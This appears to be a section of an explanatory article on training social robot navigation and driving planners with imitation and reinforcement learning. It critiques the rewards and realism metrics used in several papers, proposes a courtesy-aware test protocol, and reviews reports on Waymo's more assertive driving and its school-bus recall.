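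In *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written rewards reduce social behavior to static criteria and that imitation accumulates errors. They try to improve imitation, while other researchers train robots by imitation first and then use reinforcement learning, as is also done with self-driving cars.

### What SocialNav learns before RL

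*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Amap, Alibaba's map service, gives the most detailed example. The robot plans its next five waypoints from recent camera images, its recent positions and a destination.

The model has two parts. The "brain", a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, interprets the scene and can outline the ground where walking is acceptable or explain a decision in text. The "action expert" uses the brain's internal representation of the scene to produce a path by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. It starts from random numbers and turns them into a path in five steps, so it can produce different paths for the same scene.

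Guo and colleagues trained the model on about 7 million samples:

| Training data | Samples | Source of the behavior or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Paths reconstructed from city videos | 2.0 million | People walking with a camera |
| Paths in simulated scenes | 1.7 million | A route planner, on walkways that people had marked |
| Robot recordings | 340,000 | Robots in public datasets, including SCAND |
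| Images with acceptable walking areas outlined | 1.2 million | Human annotators |
| Written reasoning about what the robot should do | 825,000 | A larger vision-language model |
| General questions about images | 1.0 million | Existing datasets |

Much of this is not human behavior. The written reasoning about social norms, for example, is a language model's prediction of what people expect. The human annotators judged only which surfaces were acceptable (pavements, crosswalks and plazas) and which were not (traffic lanes, cycle lanes, lawns and flower beds).

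In some of the simulated paths, the robot starts to one side of its route, facing 45 to 90 degrees away from it, then returns to the route. These examples teach the robot to recover when it strays, which addresses the compounding errors of behavior cloning.

Guo and colleagues first train the model on all the data except the robot recordings. They then freeze the brain and train only the action expert on those recordings. In the third stage, they train the action expert further with reinforcement learning, still leaving the brain unchanged.

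### The SAFE-GRPO reward

Guo and colleagues use an RL method called SAFE-GRPO, which generates several paths for the same situation and makes the better ones more likely, as in the fine-tuning of traffic models described earlier. Flow matching normally has no randomness after the random starting numbers are drawn, so they add noise at each step to make the robot try more varied paths.

The reward has four terms:

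R = R_social + λ₁ · R_expert + λ₂ · R_smooth + λ₃ · R_efficiency

R_expert is higher when the path is close to a demonstration and points the same way. R_smooth favors steps of even length, and R_efficiency favors getting at least as far from the starting point as the demonstration did. The "expert" demonstrations at this stage come from the route planner in a simulated city, not from a person.

The social term compares how far the two paths stay from unacceptable ground:

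R_social = 2 · σ((d − d_expert) / 0.5)

Here d is the robot's average distance in metres from the nearest unacceptable ground, d_expert is the same average for the demonstration, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A robot that keeps the same average distance as the demonstration earns 1. It earns 1.46 if its average distance is half a metre greater and 0.54 if it is half a metre smaller.

Guo and colleagues write that this distance reflects both collision avoidance and social distancing. But they build the map from ground labels and describe no step that adds people to it. A robot would get the same reward for squeezing past someone on a wide pavement as for taking the same path with nobody there.

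The social term can even reward a robot less for following a custom. Many people would prefer a slow delivery robot to keep to the side of the pavement. Suppose the pavement is 3 metres wide with unacceptable ground on both sides, and the demonstration follows the middle, 1.5 metres from each edge. A robot that keeps to the right, 75 centimetres from the edge, earns 0.36 from the social term instead of 1.

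Averaging also weakens the term. A robot that moves onto a lawn at one of its five waypoints, where the distance is 0, can make up for this by staying 1.25 metres from the edge at the other four. Its average distance is then 1 metre, the same as if it had stayed 1 metre away throughout.

### SocialNav before and after RL

The benchmark has 180 routes, 20 in each of nine scenes that the model had not seen in training. A run succeeds if the robot gets within 3 metres of its destination with fewer than three collisions. A robot that hit something twice on every run could therefore have a perfect success rate, and Guo and colleagues do not report collisions separately.

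Their distance compliance score is the share of the robot's travel distance that is on acceptable ground, with failed runs counted as 0. A model that fails less often therefore scores higher even if the robot moves no more politely. The last column divides the score by the success rate, which removes this effect and gives the average share in successful runs.

| Training | Success | Compliance score | Acceptable ground, successful runs |
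|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of robot recordings | 65.0% | 58.0% | 89% |
| With city videos added | 76.7% | 62.9% | 82% |
| With simulated paths added | 82.2% | 69.8% | 85% |
| With norm data added | 84.4% | 78.2% | 93% |
| All data, then SAFE-GRPO | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |
| SAFE-GRPO without norm data | 80.0% | 68.1% | 85% |
| SAFE-GRPO without the social term | 84.7% | 61.4% | 72% |

"Norm data" means the outlined images, the written reasoning and the general questions.

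RL raised the success rate from 84.4% to 86.1%, a gain of three routes out of 180 that could easily be due to chance. The compliance score rose by 4.3 points, and a version based on time instead of distance rose by 4.5, from 78.4% to 82.9%. Paths became slightly less direct, as expected if the robot stops cutting across lawns.

In the last row, which matters most for courtesy, RL without the social term left success almost unchanged but cut the compliance score from 78.2% to 61.4%. In successful runs, the share of the distance on unacceptable ground rose from about 7% to 28%. The robot had learned from demonstrations and norm data to stay on walkways, then learned during RL to take shortcuts, even though the reward still favored staying near the planner's path. A builder can't assume that a custom learned by imitation will survive RL if the reward leaves it out.

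RL without the norm data lowered the social compliance score from 69.8% to 68.1% because the robot failed more often. Compliance in successful runs (last column) stayed at 85%, which does not support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that RL without the norm data makes social compliance worse. The norm data still seems useful, since adding it during imitation raised compliance in successful runs from 85% to 93%.

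The reward and the compliance score both depend on whether the robot stays on acceptable ground, so the improvement shows that RL taught the robot the rewarded behaviour and that this behaviour carried over to new scenes. It does not show that the robot treated people better, because the simulated pedestrians follow their own routes without cooperating, there are at most six per 100 metres of path, and no score measures how often the robot blocks one.

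Guo and colleagues also ran the final model on a real four-legged robot at a street crossing, in an office park and in a shopping mall. It succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, compared with 37 for CityWalker, the best earlier model they tested. They did not run the pre-RL model in these trials or ask passers-by for their opinion. They propose extending the reward to cover customs other than where to walk.

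### Rewarding the right sentence

A month later, *SocialNav-MoE* (Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao, 2025) applied imitation and RL to a model that gives advice instead of a path. Given an image, it outputs a sentence such as "Slightly turn right at a slow speed." Despite the similar name, it comes from a different team, at Hokkaido University.

The model has 5.74 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than GPT-4o but larger than SocialNav's brain. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each input. The dataset is small, with 265 images for training, doubled by changing the lighting and weather, and 60 for testing.

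The model first learns to reproduce the annotated answers. RL then rewards it for answers close in meaning to the annotated ones, with a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. BERTScore measures this closeness by using a language model to turn each word of both answers into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists to see how well the words match. A last round of supervised training follows.

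The RL stage raised the average BERTScore from 0.476 to 0.506. Some improvement was to be expected because BERTScore was also the reward, but two other measures of text similarity rose by about as much, so the gain was not just an artifact of BERTScore. A reward that required the exact annotated sentence had almost no effect (0.477), and one that counted matching letters made the answers worse (0.444).

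Similar text can describe very different behavior. "Turn slightly left" and "turn slightly right" differ by one word, but a robot that confuses them may run into someone. The annotated answer is also not always the only polite one. Kawabata and colleagues show a failure in which the annotated answer was to continue straight ahead slowly and the model's was to turn slightly right, and they consider both acceptable.

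The comparison with GPT-4o, which scored 0.254, has a similar weakness. GPT-4o had not trained on the dataset's short answers, and its score was low mainly because it wrote things that the annotation did not contain. On the part of BERTScore that measures how much of the annotation an answer covers, GPT-4o did slightly better than a version of SocialNav-MoE trained without the altered images (0.443 against 0.410). No real or simulated robot carried out any of the advice, and Kawabata and colleagues did not ask people to rate it.

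### Demonstrations that only start the training

In crowd navigation, robots trained with imitation followed by RL often imitate an algorithm rather than people. CrowdNav (2018) started training by imitating ORCA, the collision-avoidance rule described earlier. This gives the robot a better start, because a robot that begins with random movements seldom reaches its goal in a crowd and so gets little useful reward.

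The diffusion policy that Li and Garcke published in August 2026 still starts this way. It plans five velocity commands at a time, covering 1.25 seconds, then carries out the first and plans again. Li and Garcke trained it on about 3,000 episodes of ORCA, followed by 12 million steps of RL among simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot. These are the results in their version of the simulator with walls:

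| Controller | Reached goal | Time to goal | Intrusion into personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 47.0% | 21.3 s | 1.35% |
| CrowdNav++ | 74.5% | 13.4 s | 8.53% |
| Li and Garcke's policy | 84.7% | 10.9 s | 6.81% |

The robot trained with RL succeeded far more often than its demonstrator and took half as long. Planning several steps together helped a lot, since a version that planned one step at a time reached its goal in only 73.7% of runs. But the trained robot entered people's personal space about five times as often as ORCA. The size of that increase is uncertain because the published figure for ORCA in the original simulator, which has no walls, is 19.61%, and walls alone seem unlikely to explain the difference between that figure and the one used in this comparison.

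This kind of training preserves no human courtesy, because the demonstrations contained none. ORCA has no rule for letting someone out of a lift first or for not walking between two people who are talking. Nothing keeps the robot's behavior close to the demonstrations afterwards either, because Li and Garcke's RL algorithm limits only the size of each update. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* also uses non-human demonstrations, since its starting policy imitates successful runs by robots trained with RL.

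Replacing ORCA with a person would fix only the first problem. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 33.8 hours of walking videos to reconstruct the scene, the pedestrians and the path of the person filming. A robot that imitated the person filming reached its goal in 55.3% of test episodes. RL starting from this imitation raised the success rate to 90.0%, but RL from scratch reached 91.4%, so the researchers dropped imitation.

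The robot still learns from human behavior, because the pedestrians around it replay the recorded walks. The reward covers progress, arrival, collisions, time and jerky or backward motion, but not courtesy. In the main test, the robot reached its goal in 92.6% of episodes and averaged only 0.24 seconds per trip within 1.2 metres of anyone.

The robot's speed is less reassuring, because it averaged 1.28 m/s with a maximum of 1.3 m/s. It can hardly ever have slowed down to let someone pass. The people who filmed the test videos averaged about 1.1 m/s. The robot seems to hurry, as reward-trained cars do, but the pedestrians were replayed from recordings and couldn't react to it, so we can't tell whether its speed would bother anyone.

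### Learning from an operator's corrections

*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowPilot, a model that relies on human demonstrations throughout training and uses no written reward. FlowPilot first imitates 300 hours of driving by operators who steered 281 pavement robots remotely. It then drives a robot while an operator watches and takes over when the model plans something unsafe or rude.

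Each takeover produces a pair of paths, the one the operator took and the one the model had planned. Training makes the operator's kind of path more likely relative to the model's. A KL penalty, taken in the direction from the learner to the pretrained model, keeps the learner's choices close to the pretrained model's. He and colleagues avoid pushing the model directly away from the exact path it had planned, because similar paths may be good.

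Learning from corrections suits courtesy well, because an operator can recognize a rude maneuver without having a formula for it. The corrections also come from situations the robot encounters. However, some of the corrections came from a route planner in a simulator, and the planner does not account for courtesy.

He and colleagues report that IR, apparently the rate of interventions, fell by 40% after this tuning. As with SocialNav, the test resembles the training signal, since the model learned from interventions and the test counted them. Here, at least, a person made the judgment, but an operator may step in for a kerb as well as for a pedestrian, and sees the encounter from the robot's side.

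### How often people judge the result

The table compares the five systems by where their behavior comes from and who or what judged it:

| System | From demonstrations | From reward or correction | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Walking routes and recovery from mistakes | Distance from unacceptable ground, closeness to a planner's path, smoothness, progress | Simulator, and success in 60 real trials |
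| Kawabata and colleagues | Annotated advice | Similarity to the same kind of advice | Text similarity |
| Li and Garcke | ORCA's avoidance moves, as a start | Reaching the goal, avoiding people and their predicted paths | Simulator |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing in the final robot's own actions | Progress and avoiding collisions among replayed people | Simulators, and success in 19 of 20 real trials |
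| He and colleagues | Operators' steering | Operators' corrections, plus some from a planner | Simulator, and interventions on real robots |

None of these results is a rating by the pedestrians, and the lack of such ratings seems to be common. Kabir and Mysorewala reviewed more than 100 works on deep RL for social navigation and found that only about half had been run on a physical robot. In the survey's comparison tables, the share is lower, at 25 of 65. Researchers who used a physical robot did not necessarily ask the people nearby what they thought, and the survey does not count how many did.

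Researchers also measure success and collisions more often than courtesy. In the survey, 65% of works reported how often the robot succeeded and 57% how often it collided, but only 27% reported comfort or intrusion into personal space. Only 1.9% reported naturalness, and only one or two works reported yielding or queuing.

*A Generative Approach for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Tsai and Oh, 2020) combines imitation of recorded pedestrians with a penalty for coming within 50 centimetres of a person. In tests on recorded crowds, the penalty raised the share of trips without an uncomfortably close approach from 82% to 97%, but lowered the share that reached their destination from 97% to 85%. Tsai and Oh also sought people's opinions by having them walk around a real robot without knowing whether it was running this model or an ordinary collision-avoidance planner.

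Over all 18 runs, with two to six pedestrians, participants judged each controller socially compliant 67% of the time. With six pedestrians, they judged the imitation-based model compliant 75% of the time and the planner 58%. Tsai and Oh conclude that people strongly preferred their model in larger groups, which is a lot to infer from so few runs. But participants' judgments could reveal differences that a success rate would have missed, because both controllers always reached the goal without hitting anyone.

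## Testing a planner for safety, human-likeness and courtesy

Safety, human-likeness and courtesy need separate measurements, because a planner can improve on one and get worse on another.

### Collisions, fault and severity

Researchers test safety by counting collisions and departures from the road, and they usually also try to determine who caused each collision. Cornelisse and colleagues blame the tested car if the other vehicle was in front of it at impact and the tested car was moving toward that vehicle. Under this rule, a car rear-ended at a red light is rightly not blamed, but neither is a car that cuts in too closely and is rear-ended. A builder should therefore report total collisions alongside at-fault ones and watch recordings of the collisions not blamed on the tested car.

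Cornelisse and colleagues calculate the tested car's change in velocity at impact, their measure of severity, as

Δv = m_other / (m_car + m_other) · 1.1 · closing speed

where the m's are masses and the factor 1.1 allows for a slight bounce. If two equally heavy cars close at 10 m/s, each changes velocity by 5.5 m/s. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a pedestrian of 75 kg at the same speed, the car's velocity changes by only 0.5 m/s, but the pedestrian's changes by 10.5 m/s. A severity figure for the tested car alone would therefore list this crash among the mildest. The builder should calculate Δv for both parties and report the larger one.

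### Distance from the recorded driver

The simplest measure of human-likeness is the average distance between the tested car and the recorded driver's position at the same moment. It was 14.1 metres for Cornelisse and colleagues' unanchored self-play cars and 5.9 metres for the anchored ones. Splitting this distance into parts along and across the road, as in the earlier comparison of these cars, shows whether the car's pace or its route differs from the driver's.

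This measure can penalize courtesy. Suppose the recorded driver continued at 10 m/s, but the tested car lets a pedestrian cross and loses two seconds. The car is then 20 metres behind for the rest of the trip, although both choices were normal. One remedy is to simulate several futures and score only the one closest to the recording. Another is to compare the general character of the driving instead of exact positions, which is the idea behind the realism score.

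### How the realism score works

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score to rate traffic simulators. A model receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, moving every road user in the scene. The score measures how probable the traffic recorded in those eight seconds is, based on the 32 simulations.

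The calculation has four steps:

1. Select the road users to score, which are only some of those simulated. For each one, extract features such as speed, distance to the nearest other road user and distance to the road edge.
2. For each feature, make a histogram of the values in all 32 futures.
3. Look up how probable the recorded values are under that histogram, and average over time. The average is geometric, meaning that it averages the logarithms and then converts back.
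4. Take a weighted average of the features, then average over scenes.

Suppose the recorded driver spends six seconds at 8–10 m/s and two seconds at 4–6 m/s. The simulated car is in the faster range 60% of the time and in the slower range 20% of the time. Its likelihood for speed is

0.6^0.75 · 0.2^0.25 = 0.46

A perfect copy of the recording would score 0.75^0.75 · 0.25^0.25, or 0.57, well below 1. In Montali and colleagues' test, the recordings themselves scored 0.56 for speed and 0.72 overall.

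Collisions and road departures are yes-or-no features. If the recorded driver never collided and the simulated car collides in 8 of 32 futures, the likelihood of the recorded outcome is about 0.75.

The original version gave these two features double weight, so together they made up 36% of the total. The weights have since changed, and Pei and colleagues list the 2025 values as 0.25 each for collisions and leaving the road, 0.10 each for distance to the nearest road user and time to collision, and 0.05 each for speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration, distance to the road edge and running red lights. Time to collision is how long a vehicle would take to hit the one ahead if both kept their speed.

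Nothing on this list measures who yielded or whether one driver made another brake. The histograms also don't capture the order of events. A car that slows down for three seconds before a crosswalk can get the same likelihood for speed as one that slows down for three seconds after it.

### Gaining realism by driving more rudely

Two invented policies both merge into traffic. Policy A leaves a wide gap, and the driver behind brakes at 0.5 m/s² on average. Policy B cuts in, and the driver behind brakes at 3 m/s², but B is better at staying on the road. Features not in the table have the same likelihood for both policies.

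| Feature | Weight | Policy A | Policy B | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.96 | +0.015 |
| Distance to nearest road user | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.004 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.003 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.002 |
| Total | | | | +0.006 |

The extra braking lowers B's score only if the challenge scores the driver behind. The table assumes it does, but acceleration has a weight of only 0.05, and better lane keeping more than makes up for the loss. A gain of 0.006 is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest scores of the eight leading models that Pei and colleagues compared.

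Training directly on the score, as some of the fine-tuning methods described earlier do, would favor policy B.

### When a better driver scores lower

The scores in Cornelisse and colleagues' June 2026 study show a similar disagreement between realism and safety:

| Policy | Realism score | At-fault collisions, replayed drivers | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without anchor | 0.680 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
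| Self-play with 30-minute anchor | 0.725 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| SMART, trained on 52 days of driving | 0.755 | 1.6% | 6.1% |

The anchor improved both realism and safety. SMART, the imitation model, was the most realistic of the three, but it caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy among replayed drivers and had about thirty times as many among copies. Training the anchor on more than 30 minutes of data did not raise the realism score further.

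Much of the imitation models' advantage probably comes from smooth, human-like motion, which is useful but does not make up for a crash. In *SPACeR*, the anchor scored 0.025 higher than the self-play cars trained with it. It scored 0.079 higher on motion features, which count for a fifth of the total and so account for about 0.016 of that gap.

The score can also penalize a policy for driving too safely, because the policy has to reproduce errors in the recorded data to get full marks. For the blog post *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse, the June 2026 study's first author, sampled 5,000 scenes from the Waymo training data. A collision appeared in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and a road departure in 16.3%. Most of these events probably never happened, because a slightly misplaced outline is enough to make two cars overlap in the data.

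Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver that moved exactly like the recorded people but never collided or left the road, and it got 0.72. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) compares this with 0.82 for a driver that reproduces the false collisions and road departures in the recordings, and cites the difference as a reason to use another main measure. The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. At the error rates Cornelisse found, these errors should lower the score by about 0.05, half the reported difference. Cornelisse reports 0.82 for perfect copies of a cleaned set of scenes, so the two scores may not come from the same scenes.

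The score is also insensitive to repeated crashes within a single future. When Cornelisse added an artificial collision at every time step of one future, the score hardly changed. Adding one collision to each of the 32 futures lowered it from 0.82 to 0.57.

Realism scores from different papers can be compared only if the scenes and the version of the score match. Pure self-play cars scored 0.64 in Distelzweig and colleagues' interactive scenes, 0.680 in the June 2026 study and 0.710 in *SPACeR*. Emerge Lab's documentation for the PufferDrive simulator lists 0.737 for self-play on a small cleaned dataset, where the recordings themselves score 0.832. Montali and colleagues' recordings scored 0.72, so that score can mean perfect imitation in one test and mediocre driving in another. Anyone who publishes a realism score should include the recordings' score on the same scenes.

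The score also depends on how the policy generates futures. One model by Montali and colleagues scored 11% higher when it generated varied futures than when it repeated its most likely future 32 times. Anyone comparing two policies should therefore sample both the same way.

### Measuring what the planner does to other people

A high realism score doesn't imply courtesy, and neither does cautious driving. In the interactive scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues' cautious cars scored 0.65 for realism and their aggressive cars scored 0.67. The cautious cars also had the worst likelihoods for collisions and time to collision of the three driving styles, which the researchers attribute to hesitation that provokes conflicts. A car that stops for no visible reason, even out of caution, makes the driver behind it brake.

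To measure courtesy, the builder has to look at the other person. Cornelisse recommends measuring how drivers accept gaps, yield and negotiate. These measures cover most of that:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extra braking | The other driver's hardest braking with the planner, minus the same figure in a comparison run | Drivers who swerve or give up a turn instead |
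| Delay | Extra time the other person needs to reach a fixed point | An unpleasant encounter that costs no time |
| Gap | Distance to the car behind, divided by that car's speed | Whether the driver had already slowed down to make room |
| Yielding | How often the person who should go first does | A stop so late that the pedestrian was unsure |
| Personal space | Seconds within a stated distance of someone | Detours people make farther away |
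| Ratings | Judgments by the people the robot encountered | Small differences, unless many people take part |

The extra inconvenience attributed to a planner depends on the comparison run, just as it depends on the alternative worlds in Sun and colleagues' courtesy formula. Removing the robot gives the total inconvenience of its presence, some of which is unavoidable in traffic. A more useful comparison replaces the planner with the recorded human driver. If the driver behind brakes at 2.5 m/s² for the planner and at 0.5 m/s² for the human in the same merge, the planner caused 2 m/s² more braking than the human did.

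In this comparison, the recorded human follows a fixed path and cannot react if a simulated partner does something new, so the human may seem to barge in. It is safest to use only the first few seconds of an encounter, before the simulation differs much from the recording.

Averages can hide rude behavior. If 99 drivers don't have to brake and one has to brake at 5 m/s², the average is 0.05 m/s². The builder should also report how often the planner makes someone brake harder than a fixed limit. The 3 m/s² in the UN rule for automated merging is a reasonable limit, although a planner can be rude even when it causes much gentler braking.

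### What each kind of simulated partner can reveal

Log replay shows whether a planner fits in with human traffic, but the recorded road users don't react to it. In Waymo's *Sim Agents*, Montali and colleagues list this as an inherent problem and warn that replay makes people look far more aggressive than they are.

It can also hide rudeness. Suppose a planner merges 8 metres ahead of a replayed car that is 5 m/s faster:

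- If the planner keeps its speed, the replayed car hits it from behind after 1.6 seconds. The test records a collision, but the usual rule does not count it as the planner's fault.
- If the planner accelerates at 2 m/s², the two cars reach the same speed after 2.5 seconds, when they are 1.75 metres apart. The test records no collision at all.

A human driver would have braked in both cases, probably hard. An evaluator who counted only at-fault collisions would give the planner a perfect score both times.

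The builder can still get some information about courtesy from replay by calculating how hard the driver behind would have needed to brake. At a closing speed of 5 m/s and with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, the gap shrinks from 8 metres to 6 before the driver starts braking. If the planner keeps its speed, the driver must then brake at 5² / (2 · 6), or about 2.1 m/s², to avoid contact, and harder to keep a comfortable distance. The calculation needs only the recorded positions and speeds, so it takes little work to add to an existing test.

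Reactive traffic lets the builder measure how much other cars brake for the planner, but the result depends on how those cars are modeled. Montali and colleagues consider cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model too accommodating. These cars brake for nearly anyone, so a planner that forces its way in may never crash. Its rudeness then shows in the other cars' braking, which most benchmarks don't report.

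Learned traffic models can react more like people, but a builder has to test them before relying on them. If simulated drivers run into a well-behaved car, their reactions to a rude one are poor evidence of how people would react. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) measures how simulated vehicles behave around an automated one. It counts how many cause a collision with the automated vehicle or get dangerously close to hitting it from behind, and how often they accelerate or brake at more than 6 m/s². It also checks for vehicles that drive in the wrong direction for at least half a second.

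The cars trained in *SPACeR* are a possible compromise. The paper reports that, when used as traffic, they react better than imitation models and avoid many of the false collisions those models cause. That makes them promising as the other cars in a courtesy test, but avoiding collisions doesn't show that they brake when a person would.

Self-play is a useful check that training worked. A planner that crashes into copies of itself isn't ready for anything else. But good results in self-play can depend on conventions that only the copies share, so they are weak evidence of how the planner will behave around people.

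A planner's score can change a lot depending on which other drivers it is tested with. Distelzweig and colleagues score a run as zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort, lane alignment and staying near the center of the lane. In the interactive scenes, their simple-reward self-play planner scored 59.5 out of 100 when tested with copies of itself, 46.7 when the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars and 38.8 with replayed drivers.

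The choice of test scenes can reverse a ranking, so a builder who tests only one kind could easily choose the wrong planner. In traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model, the same planner beat the rule-based PDM 46.7 to 24.0 in the interactive scenes but lost 58.8 to 63.7 in randomly chosen ones. PDM's caution works well on ordinary roads but poorly when it has to negotiate with other traffic.

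### Asking the people around the robot

Crowd navigation researchers have thought more about what to measure than driving researchers have. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis et al., 2023) lists eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, being proactive and responding to context. Counting collisions measures only part of safety, and time spent in people's personal space is at best a rough measure of comfort.

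It is much less clear which of the usual metrics match people's opinions. The discomfort map that Kou and colleagues used is one of the better-supported measures, but the ratings from people standing still don't show that it predicts what someone in a hurry will think of a robot crossing their path.

Fixed distances have weaker support. CrowdNav penalizes the robot for coming within 20 centimetres of a person, Tsai and Oh used 50 centimetres, and Wang and colleagues reported time spent within 1.2 metres. A robot that passes everyone at 60 centimetres meets the first two standards but is intrusive by the third. A builder who can't decide between them should report results at several distances.

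A better solution is to collect ratings and measurements from the same encounters. People walk past the robot and rate it without knowing which planner controls it, while the builder records their delay, their detour and their closest distance to the robot. If delay predicts the ratings and distance doesn't, later simulator tests should give more weight to delay. Participants need a destination so that the builder can measure delay and detour.

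Such studies usually have too few people. Tsai and Oh saw a difference of 75% against 58% with six pedestrians. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that large, a study needs about 120 independent judgments of each controller. Ten judgments from the same person provide less evidence than ten from different people.

The driver behind a car or the pedestrian at the curb can usually judge its courtesy better than its passengers can. Passengers can tell whether the ride was smooth, but they may not notice that someone else had to brake, and they benefit when the car cuts in. A driving simulator in which a person drives the other car is a safe way to start testing.

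### A test protocol

The following procedure combines these tests. The limits in it are suggestions, and the builder should fix them before seeing any results.

1. Collect two sets of at least 1,000 scenes that the planner has not trained on. Choose one at random and the other for conflicts, such as crossing paths, merges and blocked lanes. Add constructed scenes with a clear right of way, as in the earlier stop-line and crosswalk tests.
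2. Run every scene with replayed people, with a rule-based reactive model, with a learned reactive model and with copies of the planner. Keep at least one of the reactive models out of training. Include hesitant partners as well as assertive ones.
3. Record total and at-fault collisions, road departures and Δv for both parties. For human-likeness, record the distance from the recording and the realism score with its separate parts. For courtesy, record extra braking, delay, gaps and who yielded. Among pedestrians, add time in personal space.
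4. Run the same tests on the recorded human driver, an imitation model, a simple rule-based planner and a version of the planner trained without any courtesy terms or human data. Include a robot that never moves. Montali and colleagues note that a policy like this can have no collisions at all, so it will expose any measure that rewards doing nothing.
5. Train the planner with at least five random seeds, and report the worst result as well as the average. Cornelisse and colleagues list only one training seed in their settings, so their margins of error probably leave out differences between training runs.
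6. Watch the recordings of every collision, the hardest braking that the planner imposed, and a random sample of uneventful runs.
7. Test the versions that pass with people, first in a controlled space and then where the robot will work.

The builder should keep these results separate rather than combine them into one number. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* plots saved versions of its policy by success and realism, and keeps those that no other version beats on both. The paper adapted a driving policy from Boston to Singapore, raising success from 42% to over 90% and realism from 0.679 to about 0.765. Adding imposed braking as a third measure would show whether a version succeeded by making other people brake.

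Versions that fail a safety limit should not be on the plot at all. Any of these results should stop a release:

- The planner causes a collision that could seriously injure someone, and the recording does not point to a simulator error.
- The upper end of the confidence interval for at-fault collisions is above the limit. With no collisions in n independent scenes, the upper end of a 95% interval is about 3/n, so 1,000 clean runs can only rule out rates above 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.
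- The planner makes others brake harder than 3 m/s² more often than the recorded human drivers do in the same scenes.
- It regularly takes the right of way from people who should go first, even if nobody crashes.
- It passes with the partners it trained with but fails with the ones kept out of training.
- One of the training seeds produces a planner that fails any of these tests, and nobody can explain why.

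A low realism score alone shouldn't stop a release, since a driver who never makes mistakes would also score low, but it is a reason to look at the score's separate parts. If speed is the problem, the planner may be hurrying or holding people up, and the courtesy measures should show which. If realism rises but the planner also makes other drivers brake more, that needs the same attention, because the planner may have learned to copy the recorded drivers' impatience.

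## Deciding which human habits a robot should copy

For years, Waymo's driverless taxis were known in San Francisco for being polite and slow. One regular passenger told The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that her taxi had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while someone unloaded furniture. By then, the cars had become pushier. One set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and another accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had walked past its front. In September, police in San Bruno had stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because California had no way to cite a car without a driver. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* reports that a law due to take effect in July 2026 would hold the operator liable.

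Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said it had to do this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not block traffic either. A human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck therefore goes around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Ludwick did not comment on specific violations. As for the secondhand story of a rolling stop, Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

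SFist (2025) reported in June, before the Journal did, that Waymos had begun to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crosswalk. It also reported that David Margines, another Waymo product director, had confirmed that engineers were testing such behavior.

But the older cars were not always courteous. Ionescu (2024) reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that a Washington Post columnist recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past while he tried to use a marked crosswalk. The timidity has not disappeared either. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) includes complaints from May 2026 about cars that freeze at minor obstacles and cause jams.

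Ludwick's comments establish that Waymo wanted more assertive cars, but the public record does not show whether imitation, reward or written rules caused the change. Waymo could have used recordings of more assertive drivers, increased the reward for progress, or added a rule that permits crossing a double line. Its researchers helped develop BC-SAC, which combines imitation and reward, but that doesn't show which method the taxis use.

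### School buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo traced one of the faults that followed to a courtesy. It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then calculated that they were blocking the bus and drove past it. Waymo explained this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall filing with the US vehicle safety regulator. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. By mid-November, it had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

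Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But its cars continued to pass school buses. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, is studying a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was stopped.

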